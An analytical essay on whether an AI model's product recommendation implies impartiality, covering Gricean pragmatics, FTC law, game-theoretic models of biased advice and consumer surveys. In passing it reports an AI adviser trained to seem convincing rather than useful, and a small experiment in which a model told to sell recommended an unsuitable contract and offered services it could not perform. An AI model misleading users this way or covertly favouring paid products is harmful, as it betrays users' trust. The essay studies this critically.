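The objection may be right that the buyer merely presumed impartiality and the recommendation didn't imply it. But Grice also noted that speakers who quietly violate a maxim are liable to mislead. Suppose a company knows that users presume its assistant is working only for them, and takes money to have it do otherwise. The users then hold a false belief that the company could have corrected and profits from. It makes little difference to them whether "I'd get the X" *implied* impartiality or the company only exploited their presumption of it. So the argument may show that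 the recommendation implies only "nothing I know of would suit you better", but it doesn't excuse hidden payments.

### Users know who pays

When a service costs nothing and shows ads, someone other than the user pays for it. People have known this about commercial television and web search for decades. If they understand a free assistant the same way, the best-judgment implication may not arise, and the buyer would be in the same position as a shopper talking to a store clerk. This is an objection to the presumption that the assistant has no purpose but the buyer's, on which the derivation depends. The objection doesn't require users to like ads, so surveys of whether people would accept ads in an assistant don't settle it.

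However, knowing that advertisers fund a service is different from knowing that they influence what it recommends. Readers of a newspaper full of restaurant ads may realise that the ads help pay for the paper, but they still expect its critic to judge the food on its merits.

Web search is the closest precedent because it was also free and funded by ads. In a 2013 letter that Szóka and colleagues cite, FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. The FTC would have had no reason to do this if knowing who pays were enough to remove any suggestion of impartiality.

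Context also cancels an implicature only when both sides share the relevant knowledge, as when two surveyors listing buildings both know why they are doing it. If a company tells users that ads don't influence its assistant's answers, it can't expect them to know that ads do. Subscribers to an ad-free plan have even less reason to suspect this, since they have already paid.

Some users will be cynical about anything with an ad beside it, while others won't give it any thought. Under FTC rules, if a claim conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The rule doesn't cover every misunderstanding. The FTC's example of an exception is the belief, held by "a few misguided souls," that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. To defend a paid recommendation, a company would therefore have to show that hardly any reasonable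 user took it to be impartial, not just that some users realized it wasn't.

The argument does succeed where users know that payments affect the recommendations themselves. If an assistant began every shopping conversation by explaining that brands pay to rank higher, "I'd get the X" would no longer imply an impartial choice. The same would happen without a notice if paid recommendations became so common that everyone expected them, which means the argument could become correct over time. But a company can't bring that about by taking payments in secret, because a practice users don't know about can't change what they may conclude from a recommendation.

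### Many questions have no best answer

Some commuters want headphones that block the most noise, and others want a pair that doesn't pinch. Even for a single buyer, there may be no fact about whether better sound is worth a tighter fit. If there is no such fact, "the X is best for you" can't be false, and a company that takes money to recommend the X hasn't implied anything false.

The FTC's critics emphasize that some questions have no single correct answer. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT also named Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini named Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. Sayyed makes the same point about advice on a marriage or a draft of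 a persuasive essay, and concludes that departing from "the best output" in such cases isn't a misrepresentation that anyone could prove false.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF extend the argument to the models. A language model is not much use as an assistant after initial training alone, so developers train it further, partly using people's preferences between answers. Because developers make choices at every stage, the groups conclude that there is no unaltered version of the assistant for a developer to return to. ZwillGen likewise denies that models have a natural state for developers to corrupt.

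The argument is weaker for headphones than for influential Americans. Someone who asks for a noise-cancelling pair under $100 has ruled out most of the market, and a $300 pair is a wrong answer. But several pairs will usually remain, and there may well be no fact about which is best.

Even so, a verdict is different from an account of how someone reached it. Suppose a wine judge takes a bribe to award the gold medal to one of several excellent wines. There may be no fact about which wine was best, so the verdict isn't false. But if the judge says "I tasted them blind and liked this one most", that statement is false however good the wine is. A claim to have chosen impartially is also an account of how the speaker reached a verdict.

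American law recognises this distinction. The FTC said in 1983 that it generally wouldn't act against correctly stated opinions if consumers understood their source and limitations. It made exceptions for opinions the speaker doesn't honestly hold or whose basis the speaker misrepresents.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) took a similar view of statements to investors in a case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion can't be misleading. Justice Elena Kagan found "more than a kernel of truth" in this, the ABA Journal reported, but held that an opinion can also convey facts about how the speaker formed it. One of her examples was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer.

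The Court also said that an opinion isn't misleading just because the speaker leaves out a known fact on the other side. By the same reasoning, an assistant can recommend the X without listing every complaint about it. A payment that helped decide the recommendation is different because it is part of how the assistant chose the X. The analogy is imperfect because investors expect more care from a formal filing than a shopper expects from a chat about headphones. But the shopper only needs to assume that nobody paid for the recommendation, not that the assistant investigated thoroughly.

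Szóka and colleagues describe a case in which a court examined the basis of a claim without ruling on the claim itself. Agora Financial published a book containing a regimen for type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland declined to assess whether the regimen worked, but found that Agora had misrepresented it as "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, since there was no evidence of any scientific test of that claim.

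Sayyed's own proposal allows for this approach. It would limit the FTC to matters it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it identified or avoided specified data. Whether a payment affected a ranking is also something the FTC can verify.

Impartiality doesn't require a neutral model. A developer has to decide how much weight an assistant gives to price and comfort, and can do so by asking what users would want. If the developer favors a product because its maker paid, that decision isn't based on what users want.

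Refusals raise a harder problem. If a commuter asks for a gadget to silence other passengers' phones, an assistant may refuse to recommend a signal jammer, which is illegal to use in the United States. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety rule steers users away from their objectives in the same formal sense as an undisclosed ideological aim. In Sayyed's view, companies should have to disclose both or neither, unless evidence shows that users expect only one.

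A defender of the best-judgment implication can reply that users see refusals but not payments. Still, most users presumably know that assistants have rules to protect other people, so a recommendation can't quite imply that the assistant considered *only* the user's interests. It can imply at most that, among the options those rules allow, the assistant gave no weight to anyone else's gain. And where no single answer is best, it implies only that the assistant knows of no better choice for the user. Both of these weaker implications still rule out a hidden payment.

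### A language model has no intentions to communicate

In a 1957 paper, Grice distinguished the way dark clouds mean rain from the way speakers mean things. On his account, a speaker who means something intends the audience to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. If a language model has no such intentions, a recommendation such as "I'd get the X" is more like a cloud than like a friend's advice. Users can draw conclusions from it, but it has no implicatures.

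This argument would rule out every implicature, including the best-judgment one. If it were sound, an assistant that told a driver looking for petrol "There's a petrol station round the corner" wouldn't be implying that the station was open. But drivers would have a legitimate complaint if a company had its assistant send them to stations the company knew were closed. That is a reason to suspect the argument, though it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

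Philosophers and linguists disagree about what language models do when they produce sentences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help with an attacking bear, it can't give useful advice. Today's assistants can answer questions about bears, and companies train them on more than plain text, but a good answer isn't enough to establish whether there is an intention behind it.

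Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) compared a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. On this comparison, "I'd get the X" is a line in a role, and actors don't assert their lines. Fintan Mallory has defended a related view, fictionalism, on which users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat a chatbot's output as speech. They can still learn true things that way, as readers can learn history from a novel.

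Other philosophers think a model's words can have content even if no humanlike mind produces them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argued that a model's words may refer to things in the world because the text it learned from has the right history. The assistant's "X" would then refer to a pair of headphones because people who wrote about those headphones called them that. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever took a similar approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). But a word can refer to headphones without anyone recommending them.

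On Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's stricter account, an entity can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They allow that training for accuracy may give a chatbot's outputs that function, but they think current chatbots don't meet the sanction condition. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne proposed an intermediate category, *proto-assertion*, drawing on how children develop the ability to assert things.

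Several of these views support the sceptic's premise that an assistant doesn't assert things as a person does. But to conclude that "I'd get the X" implies nothing, the sceptic also has to hold that an implicature requires a speaker who intends it.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul's reading of Grice casts doubt on that. In a 2002 paper, Saul emphasised that Grice's definition of conversational implicature depends on what the audience must suppose the speaker thinks in order to keep treating the speaker as cooperative. This makes implicature partly a matter of what listeners *should* conclude, which may differ from what the speaker hopes they will conclude and from what they do conclude.

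In a variation on Grice's reference letter, a referee praises only a student's typing, hoping to hint that the student is no good at philosophy, but the job is for a typist. The employer can make sense of the letter without the hint, so the referee fails to implicate it. A speaker's intention is therefore not enough to create an implicature. If it isn't necessary either, the relevant question about an assistant is what its users are entitled to assume, which can be a good deal even about a machine.

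Saul's reading doesn't fully answer the sceptic, though. Grice's definition also requires the speaker to think that the listener can work the message out, and a language model may not think this. Wayne Davis, another philosopher of language, rejects Grice's approach and holds that speakers implicate only what they intend to.

Both difficulties are easier to handle if the speaker is the company. People at a company can think about what users will conclude from a recommendation, and OpenAI's promises suggest that its staff have done so. A taxi meter has no intentions, but passengers may assume that its fare follows the official rates, and a cab firm that rigs its meters misleads them.

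The comparison with a taxi meter also helps answer the objection that nobody at the company decided to recommend the X to this particular commuter. A cab firm doesn't set each fare individually either, but it does decide how its meters calculate fares, and passengers rely on that method. An AI company can likewise decide in advance how its assistant chooses what to recommend.

In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held Air Canada liable for false information that the chatbot on its website gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

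Some of the FTC's critics also regard the company as the speaker, though for a different purpose. Szóka and colleagues write that when AI systems answer questions, the real speakers are their developers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF treat the answers as expression that the First Amendment protects. A company that used the First Amendment as a defence would find it awkward to claim as well that nobody was speaking when its assistant recommended the X. But the courts may not accept the defence. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court hasn't decided how the First Amendment applies to AI training and output. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has asked whether a human makes an expressive choice at all when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

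The argument from missing intentions is most convincing when no company is offering the answer. Suppose someone downloads a model that its developer published without any promises about its advice, runs it on a home computer and asks which headphones to get. If the model replies "I'd get the X", there may be no speaker whose purposes the user can presume to share. If the developer took money to train the model to prefer the X, it may still have wronged the user, but it would be hard to trace that wrong to anything the recommendation implied.

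## The view that the speaker's role decides what is implied

On the third view, a buyer may conclude different things from "I'd get the X" when a store clerk says it and when ChatGPT does. In Grice's terms, this view treats the best-judgment implication as particularized. It arises when the listener has good reason to take the speaker for an adviser, but not when the listener knows the speaker is there to sell. The view accepts the derivation from Grice's maxims, but only for speakers who share the buyer's purpose. It also accepts the sceptic's point that the words alone don't promise impartiality.

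Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what a recommendation still conveys when both sides know that their interests differ. It must convey something, because people regularly buy things on a clerk's advice and are often glad they did.

### Implicatures between people with conflicting interests

Courtrooms provide clear cases of people talking to each other with different goals. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) discuss the testimony of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. Bronston told a lawyer under oath that he had no Swiss bank accounts. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had any, Bronston replied that his company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Court agreed that the answer was misleading but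 held that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

Listeners took Bronston's answer as a "no", including those who didn't trust him. This is a problem for Grice's account, because the inference seems to depend on Bronston trying to help the lawyer find out, and the lawyer had little reason to believe he was. Asher and Lascarides conclude that a remark can have an implicature without real cooperation, as long as the speaker makes the kind of move a cooperative speaker would make. They call this *rhetorical cooperativity*. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on their earlier work, argues instead that speakers must cooperate linguistically even when their other preferences conflict. Both accounts allow a remark to have an implicature despite such a conflict.

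The conflict does affect how far the listener can rely on the implicature. Asher and Lascarides distinguish between safe and credible implicatures. An implicature is *safe* if the listener can treat it as part of the public record, so that the speaker can't plausibly deny having conveyed it. It is *credible* if the listener should believe it. Bronston could later say, with some justification, that he never said he had no account. He couldn't have said that if he had answered "Only my company had an account". The implied "no" would then have been safe, though still not credible to anyone who had seen his bank statements.

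A clerk who says "I'd get the X" can't plausibly deny having recommended the X. But if the shopper later complains that the Y would have suited them slightly better and earned the store less, the clerk can reply, "I never said I was ignoring what we make on them", and most people would accept that. Shoppers therefore can't safely infer that a clerk's recommendation is the clerk's best judgment of what suits them, even if some do. A friend who had secretly taken $20 from the X's maker couldn't plausibly defend themselves with the same reply.

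The Supreme Court's remedy, a follow-up question, is also easier to use with some speakers than with others. A clerk's name badge reminds shoppers that they can ask about commission. An assistant's user has no such reminder, and the answer might be unreliable because the model may have no information about who paid for what.

Most conflicts of interest are partial. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, in *Relevance in cooperation and conflict* (2012), use game theory to model how far a speaker and hearer share interests. For example, a clerk and a shopper both want the shopper to choose a product she won't return. Their interests differ mainly over how much she spends and, if a manufacturer pays the clerk a bonus, which brand she buys. So the clerk's remark that a product folds flat is about as trustworthy as a friend's, but the Clerk's claim that it's "worth the extra $50" is less trustworthy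 than a friend's.

The *persuasion knowledge model*, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, is a theory from consumer research about how listeners make this adjustment. Tannenbaum (2026) summarises it in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* as distinguishing people's beliefs about an attempt to influence them from the claims in the message. People build up these beliefs over a lifetime of dealing with ads and salespeople. When a shopper realises that "that colour really suits you" is a sales tactic, the remark takes on a different meaning for them, and they start to think about how to respond to the tactic.

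Listeners don't always keep the speaker's role in mind. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that shoppers who are busy with the conversation are less likely than onlookers to suspect a salesperson's motives, unless the motives are obvious. Defenders of the role view therefore have to specify whether an implicature depends on the role that listeners have in mind or on the role they ought to recognise. On Saul's reading of Grice, it depends on what listeners are entitled to conclude, so if a distracted shopper forgets that the clerk is selling, the mistake is the shopper's and the clerk has implied nothing false. A user who takes a secretly paid assistant for an adviser has not made that mistake, because the company gave no sign of the payment.

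### A worked example

Suppose the X and the Y are equally likely to be the best pair for any given commuter, and the seller can tell which is best. The X's maker pays the seller, who always names the X when it is best and also names it 60% of the time when the Y is best. The results for 100 commuters are as follows.

| | Seller names the X | Seller names the Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The X is best | 50 | 0 | 50 |
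| The Y is best | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The seller names the X to 80 commuters, and it is the best pair for 50 of them. A commuter who knows how the seller behaves and hears "I'd get the X" should therefore give a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, that it is the best pair for them. A commuter who thinks the seller is impartial will be certain that it is the best. The seller's words and behaviour are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the commuters believe about the seller.

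If the seller names the Y, both commuters can be certain that it is best, because this seller names the Y only when it is best. Advice against the speaker's known interest is fully convincing here, which helps explain why shoppers warm to a clerk who talks them out of the expensive pair.

The biased advice is still useful, because commuters who follow it get the right pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guess. If the two pairs cost the same, even a commuter who knows about the bias should buy the X when the seller names it. The commuters' beliefs matter when the X costs more. Suppose the right pair is worth $50 more to a commuter than the wrong one, and the X costs $30 more than the Y. The trusting commuter expects to gain $50 by choosing the X, and so pays the extra $30. The informed commuter expects to gain 0.625 × $50 − 0.375 × $50 = $12.50, and so buys the Y. The trusting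 commuter's choice is worse by $17.50 on average.

Buyers rarely know a figure like 60%, but they may suspect bias. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant favours the X in this way and a 90% chance that it is impartial. If the assistant names the X, the user should be about 94% confident that the X is best. If the assistant does favour the X, the true figure is still 62.5%. A hidden payment therefore benefits the payer most when people take the recipient for an adviser.

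### How much a known bias lets advice convey

The example doesn't explain why the seller names the X 60% of the time. A seller who earned money only on the X, and lost nothing by giving bad advice, would name it every time. Commuters who knew this would learn nothing from the recommendation. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied less extreme conflicts in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which part of a range the truth lies in.

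Suppose the right amount for a commuter to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400. The clerk knows the right amount but always wants the commuter to spend $40 more than that. Each of them likes the outcome less the further the spending is from the amount they want.

1. The clerk can't credibly name an exact amount. If the commuter took the figure at face value, the clerk would add $40. A commuter who expected this would subtract $40, so the clerk would add $80, and so on.
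2. The clerk can credibly choose between two vague messages, "a cheap pair will do" when the right amount is below $120 and "you need a good pair" when it is above.
3. A commuter who hears "a cheap pair will do" knows only that the right amount is between $0 and $120, and spends $60. One who hears "you need a good pair" spends $260.
4. When the right amount is exactly $120, the clerk would like the commuter to spend $160. Both $60 and $260 are $100 away from that, so the clerk is indifferent. For any lower amount the clerk prefers the first message, and for any higher amount the second. The clerk therefore has no reason to send the wrong one.

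If the clerk wanted the commuter to spend only $10 extra, their conversation could support up to four distinct messages. At $100 extra or more, it can't support any, so the commuter should ignore whatever the clerk says about price. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

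On this result, a speaker's role limits how precise a message the listener can reasonably take from them, rather than simply switching an implicature on or off. A listener can learn something from "You need a good pair" even if they would never believe the same speaker about a particular price. The result also assumes that the listener knows the direction and size of the bias, so a company that hides a bias can't rely on the result.

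Speakers can regain some credibility by making bad advice expensive for themselves. De Jaegher and van Rooij's survey of such models, *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* (2014), distinguishes direct, costly, noisy and imprecise signals. Crawford and Sobel's clerk uses imprecise signals. A clerk who offers free returns for a month sends a costly signal, because the offer loses the store money whenever the recommendation is wrong.

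A rule against lying also helps. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, silence is informative. If a commuter asks how well the X blocks noise and the clerk talks about its battery, the commuter can guess that it blocks noise poorly. Honest sellers benefit too, since customers have more reason to listen to them.

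### Inflated recommendations that fool nobody

A company may choose to give biased recommendations even when its customers know about the bias. Peitz and Sobolev show this in *Inflated Recommendations* with a model of a monopolist selling a new product. The product suits half of the "picky" buyers, and only the company can tell which half. The other buyers are "flexible" and value the product the same whatever its details. The company recommends the product to every picky buyer it suits and to a fraction β of those it doesn't. It commits to this policy in advance, and buyers know β. A picky buyer who receives a recommendation should raise their belief that the product suits them from 1/2 to 1/(1 + β). If β is 0.6, that is the same 62.5% as before. A picky buyer who doesn't receive one knows the product doesn't suit them.

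Suppose picky buyers value the product at $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't, flexible buyers value it at $80, and it costs the company $75 to make. The company has to charge everyone the same price. With honest recommendations, it could charge $110 and lose the flexible buyers, or charge $80, which is $30 less than the picky buyers it suits would pay. It could also inflate its recommendations by recommending the product to 60% of the picky buyers it doesn't suit. The average value to a picky buyer with a recommendation would then fall to (110 + 0.6 × 30) / 1.6 = $80. Everyone in that group would still buy at $80, so the company would make extra sales. With these numbers, inflation is the most profitable policy if picky buyers make up less than about 27% of the market.

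No one in this model believes anything false. Picky buyers who get a recommendation know the odds and pay a fair price for the gamble, but more than a third of them pay $80 for something worth $30 to them. Telling buyers about a bias can therefore prevent false beliefs without preventing bad purchases.

Peitz and Sobolev also find that a rule requiring fully informative recommendations can help or backfire. In the example, if picky buyers were 26% of the market, a company that had to be honest would raise its price to $110 and stop selling to flexible buyers. The lost sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding bad matches. How far this applies to real shops is uncertain, since few have a monopoly and fewer publish how often they recommend the wrong product.

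### What each speaker implies

A speaker who is openly selling doesn't imply impartiality. A seller still may not state falsehoods, because listeners discount a seller's enthusiasm but not their statements of fact. Sellers also may not deny having an interest in the sale or pose as independent, because listeners can allow for a bias only if they know about it.

A store clerk who says "I'd get the X" implies that it is a decent choice from the store's stock, not that the clerk disregarded the store's profit. The clerk probably doesn't need to disclose an ordinary commission, because shoppers already assume something like it. A special bonus from the X's maker is different because shoppers expect a clerk to favour making a sale, but not to favour the X over the Y on the same shelf, and they can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction. A clerk who falsely adds "I make nothing on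 this either way" has lied, and has also given the shopper a reason to infer that the recommendation is the clerk's best judgment.

It is harder to say what a recommendation from an adviser on commission implies. An insurance broker asks about the client's circumstances and offers to find the right policy, but the insurer pays the broker. On Searle's account of advice, the client can infer that the broker considers the policy suitable. The client can also infer that money played no part, because the broker has presented the service as help with the client's choice, unless the broker has explained that some insurers pay more than others. Failing to disclose payment is therefore more serious for an adviser than for a clerk. British regulators decided that disclosure wasn't enough for retail investment advice, and since the end of 2012 they have banned advisers from taking commission on new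 sales of investment products.

A branded shopping bot is like the clerk, with the shop's name at the top of the page instead of a badge. When it calls the X "the best for commuting", a customer may infer that the X is the best the shop sells for that purpose. The customer may also expect the price and stock details to be right, since they come from the shop. The bot must not invent a discount that ends tonight, claim that no other shop has anything better when the company doesn't know that, or present itself as an independent buying guide.

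A sponsored agent's recommendation implies about the same as a shop bot's: the advertiser would like the user to buy this product from its range. But the user opens the agent inside a general-purpose assistant, with no shop around it, so the label has to make clear everything a shopper would learn from a store's sign, shelves and tills. A sponsored agent can also pose as independent in an additional way, by letting the user believe that the assistant itself is still answering.

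A general-purpose assistant has no shop's name on the page, and its company may have described it as an adviser. OpenAI repeated its promise of "independent and unbiased" answers in March 2026, when it announced that it would test ads outside the United States. A ChatGPT user may therefore draw the full implication that a recommendation reflects the assistant's best judgment. An assistant could openly act as a seller, but only if its company told users so where they would notice. Until then, it may not do some things a clerk may, such as quietly favoring the products that earn the company more.

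Treating the assistant as an adviser doesn't guarantee that it will act like one, even if nobody is paying. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant whose preferences come from its training and may differ from the user's. In one example, a user is choosing between two similar products, and the developer has optimised the AI for how helpful its advice seems at the time, not for how well the purchase turns out. Such an AI might dwell on a product's surprising features because they make the advice more convincing. In a numerical case, the AI provides only accurate information, yet a rational user gains nothing from it. Users can't easily allow for this bias, because no one has a sales target from which they could infer its direction.

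### Speakers with two roles

Some shops' bots sound like advisers. A bot might ask about the customer's commute, remember that they returned a tight pair of headphones last year, and conclude, "For you, I'd get the X." Asking about the customer's needs gives them reason to think that the X meets those needs. It doesn't imply that the bot has ignored the shop's profit, as long as the customer can see whose bot it is. But a company can obscure this, for example by giving the bot a human name, calling it "your personal audio expert" and shrinking the logo. Customers may then take the bot for an adviser, and if one complains, the company can point to the logo. The company would be exploiting what Asher and Lascarides call an unsafe implicature, one that listeners naturally draw and the speaker can later deny.

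The opposite case is an assistant that takes a cut of sales. AI companies have been building the tools for this. According to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot now supports direct checkout, and Google lets brands put offers into AI Mode's shopping comparisons. A checkout inside the conversation makes commissions easy to collect, though it doesn't prove that anyone pays one.

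A company might argue that its assistant is neutral because it charges every shop the same commission rate, but that holds only between products at the same price. At 5%, the company earns $15 on a $300 pair of headphones, $5 on a $100 pair, and nothing when the assistant tells the commuter to keep their old ones. This gives the company a reason to favour expensive products, and to favour buying something over buying nothing. The recommendation is impartial only if the ranking ignores the commission, and the user can't check whether it does.

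Peitz and Sobolev extend their model to this situation by separating the company that makes recommendations from the seller, which sets the price and pays the recommender a fee. If the recommender commits to its policy and fee in advance, the outcome is the same as when a single company does both. So being separate from the shops doesn't by itself prevent an assistant from inflating its recommendations. Inflation becomes less common if buyers can take the recommendation and then buy directly from the seller, since the recommender earns nothing on those sales. Assistant users can easily do this today, but fewer will bother as paying inside the conversation becomes more convenient.

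Mixed cases also raise a difficulty for the role view, because it needs a way to determine which role a speaker has. If users' expectations determine the role, a company could turn its assistant into a seller just by getting users accustomed to biased answers. If the company's own declaration determines it, a sentence in the terms of service would be enough. It seems more reasonable to give a speaker the role that listeners are entitled to assume from its visible behaviour, setting and public statements. A critic could reply that the view then restates Grice, who already held that implicatures depend on the accepted purpose of the exchange.

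The critic is largely right, but the idea of a role does explain how people know the purpose of an exchange with a stranger. A shopper doesn't need to investigate each clerk's motives, because clerks are alike in the ways that matter and the shopper has met dozens of them. Assistants differ more in what they sell and what their companies have promised, but users see the same kind of text box for all of them.

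### Giving the adviser and the seller separate agents

A company can avoid mixed roles by using separate agents for advice and selling. OpenAI began testing a version of this on 16 September 2026, so far only with selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which speak for an advertiser and which users can choose to chat with after clicking on an ad. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reported that OpenAI labels the conversation and keeps it separate from the one the user was already having. OpenAI called these conversations "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers".

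The separation also covers users' information. OpenAI says that when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages the user sends it directly. So a commuter who told ChatGPT about a tight budget can keep that from the maker of the X, just as a shopper can keep it from a clerk.

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* relays an early description of the set-up from someone who found the option in OpenAI's ads manager. OpenAI builds a profile of the business from its website, and the advertiser writes the agent's instructions and gives it access to product listings. This suggests that the advertiser controls what the agent does. If the launched version works the same way, the agent is in effect the advertiser's clerk, even though OpenAI supplies the technology.

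On the role view, this is a good design, because a user who has clicked on an ad for the X and opened a labelled conversation knows which way the agent will lean. The setting is less reassuring, because the conversation takes place inside ChatGPT, with an agent that probably writes much like ChatGPT. The user reads the label at the start but may act on a recommendation twenty messages later, when the persuasion knowledge it prompted could have faded. The design also depends on ChatGPT itself remaining an adviser, because a labelled seller alongside it, like a labelled ad, can make ChatGPT's own answers seem more independent.

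Tannenbaum argues for the same division from the merchant's side. A general-purpose assistant should compare options and leave the user free to buy nothing, so merchants shouldn't expect it to close sales. A merchant that wants an agent to close sales should run its own, with an openly commercial role, verified facts about its products, and tools that can carry out what the agent offers. The agent should treat the buyer's requirements as fixed and tell the buyer when nothing in the range is suitable. Such an agent would be much like a good clerk and would satisfy the limits on an open seller.

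Some of the supporting evidence comes from how assistants already behave. Tannenbaum searched 279 first replies by GPT-family models to requests for buying advice, mostly from 2023 to 2025, for phrases such as "add to cart" and "book a demo". None contained one, while 63 contained phrases such as "best option" or "recommend". This fits the idea that assistants had mostly been acting as advisers, although the search could find only the listed phrases and some of the requests weren't about buying anything.

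Tannenbaum also ran a small experiment on roles, giving GPT-5-nano the same invented product facts and buyer's question twice, once told to be a truthful general-purpose assistant and once told to be a responsible sales representative. Only five scenarios produced complete pairs of replies.

| Out of five scenarios | Assistant instructions | Sales instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a concrete next step | 2 | 5 |
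| Clearly chose the product that fitted best | 3 | 3 |
| Offered to do something it had no tool for | 2 | 4 |

In one scenario, a buyer needed an office but thought they might outgrow it in six months. Under the sales instructions, the model recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. Under the assistant instructions, it described the trade-off and didn't clearly choose. Five pairs are too few to establish a general effect, and the difference in next steps could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The author also scored the replies without blinding and generated each one only once.

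Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The company behind the research has business ties to Javo, an AI sales agent of the kind the paper recommends to merchants, and the paper discloses this. The paper also cites the company's own field study, in which Javo converted 21.6% more of the visitors who engaged with it than a leading general-purpose model did with the same tools. That figure doesn't show whether buyers got what suited them. The most convincing findings are those that go against the author's interest, including the bad office contract and the model's offers to ship goods it had no means of shipping.

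The experiment also illustrates a practical problem for the role view, which is that a buyer may not know which role an AI assistant has. A buyer can usually tell a clerk from an independent adviser before either one speaks, because they are different people in different places. In Tannenbaum's scenarios, the adviser and the seller were the same model with different instructions. A real buyer would normally see neither set, so the company would have to tell them which of the two was answering.

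## What users expect and whether they notice partiality

If a speaker's role determines what a recommendation implies, people should take "I'd get the X" as more impartial from a general-purpose assistant than from a store clerk or a shop's bot. Pollsters have asked shoppers related questions, mostly for companies with something to sell, and one research team inserted ads into a chatbot's answers to see who noticed. These studies show that many people trust AI recommendations and overlook promotion in them, but provide much less evidence about what people think a recommendation conveys.

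### Whether shoppers trust an assistant more than a clerk or a shop's bot

According to *75% of Americans Say They Would Lose Trust in AI Shopping* (2026), a press release published by Georgia CEO, 60% of Millennials and 45% of all Americans trust AI shopping tools more than store associates "to provide unbiased recommendations". The Harris Poll collected these figures in an online survey of 2,180 American adults on 5–7 February 2026, sponsored by the marketing company Quad.

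But Harris didn't ask about bias. In the full results, published in Quad and The Harris Poll's *The New Rules of Retail Trust in the Age of AI* (2026), respondents agreed that they trust an AI agent "to make a better product recommendation than an in-store associate". An honest clerk who knows only the store's six pairs of headphones might give a worse recommendation than an assistant that can search thousands of reviews, so someone could agree with the statement without thinking that clerks are biased or that assistants are impartial. The press release also overstated how many shoppers use AI to spot pricing inconsistencies. It put the figure at two in three, but 66% of respondents had only called that feature appealing, and 17% currently used AI shopping agents.

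Harris asked about bias only indirectly, in a list of features for respondents to rate. In that list, 57% found "recommendations that feel less biased than influencers" somewhat or very appealing. Brands often pay influencers, so this is a low standard. People can also like the idea of a less biased recommendation without believing that they get one.

Harris also grouped together AI shopping agents with different roles, giving Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Rufus as examples. Rufus is Amazon's own shopping bot, so some respondents may have been comparing one store's clerk with another store's bot.

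A survey commissioned by PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, came closer to comparing assistants with shops' bots. It covered 4,250 adults in Britain, the United States, France and Germany who already used AI for online shopping. Vorniceanu (2026) reported that 74% preferred an independent assistant, either a universal one such as ChatGPT or Gemini (41%) or a specialist in a field such as travel (33%). Only 10% wanted an assistant built into a single retail, travel or delivery platform. But "independent" seems to mean only that the assistant isn't tied to one seller. Shoppers have good reason to want that even if they expect some bias, because such an assistant can compare prices across shops.

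Another company's survey, described in a post on Manchester Digital's website, seems to point the other way. Asked whom they would trust to recommend products, 42% of respondents preferred a brand's own AI assistant and 34% preferred ChatGPT. Six in ten said they trusted a brand-owned AI more than a general-purpose one. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since a commuter might trust a headphone maker's bot to know whether the X folds flat and still prefer to ask ChatGPT which brand to buy. Neither survey shows whose recommendation people would consider impartial.

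### What people say about paid influence

Three-quarters of the Harris respondents said they would trust AI agents less if brands were paying to influence them, and the same share said they would trust those brands less. The statement about brands began "If I learned that brands were paying to influence my AI agent". Respondents who already assumed that brands paid would have had little reason to lower their trust, so the answers suggest that many Americans did not assume this at the time. The poll closed two days before OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT.

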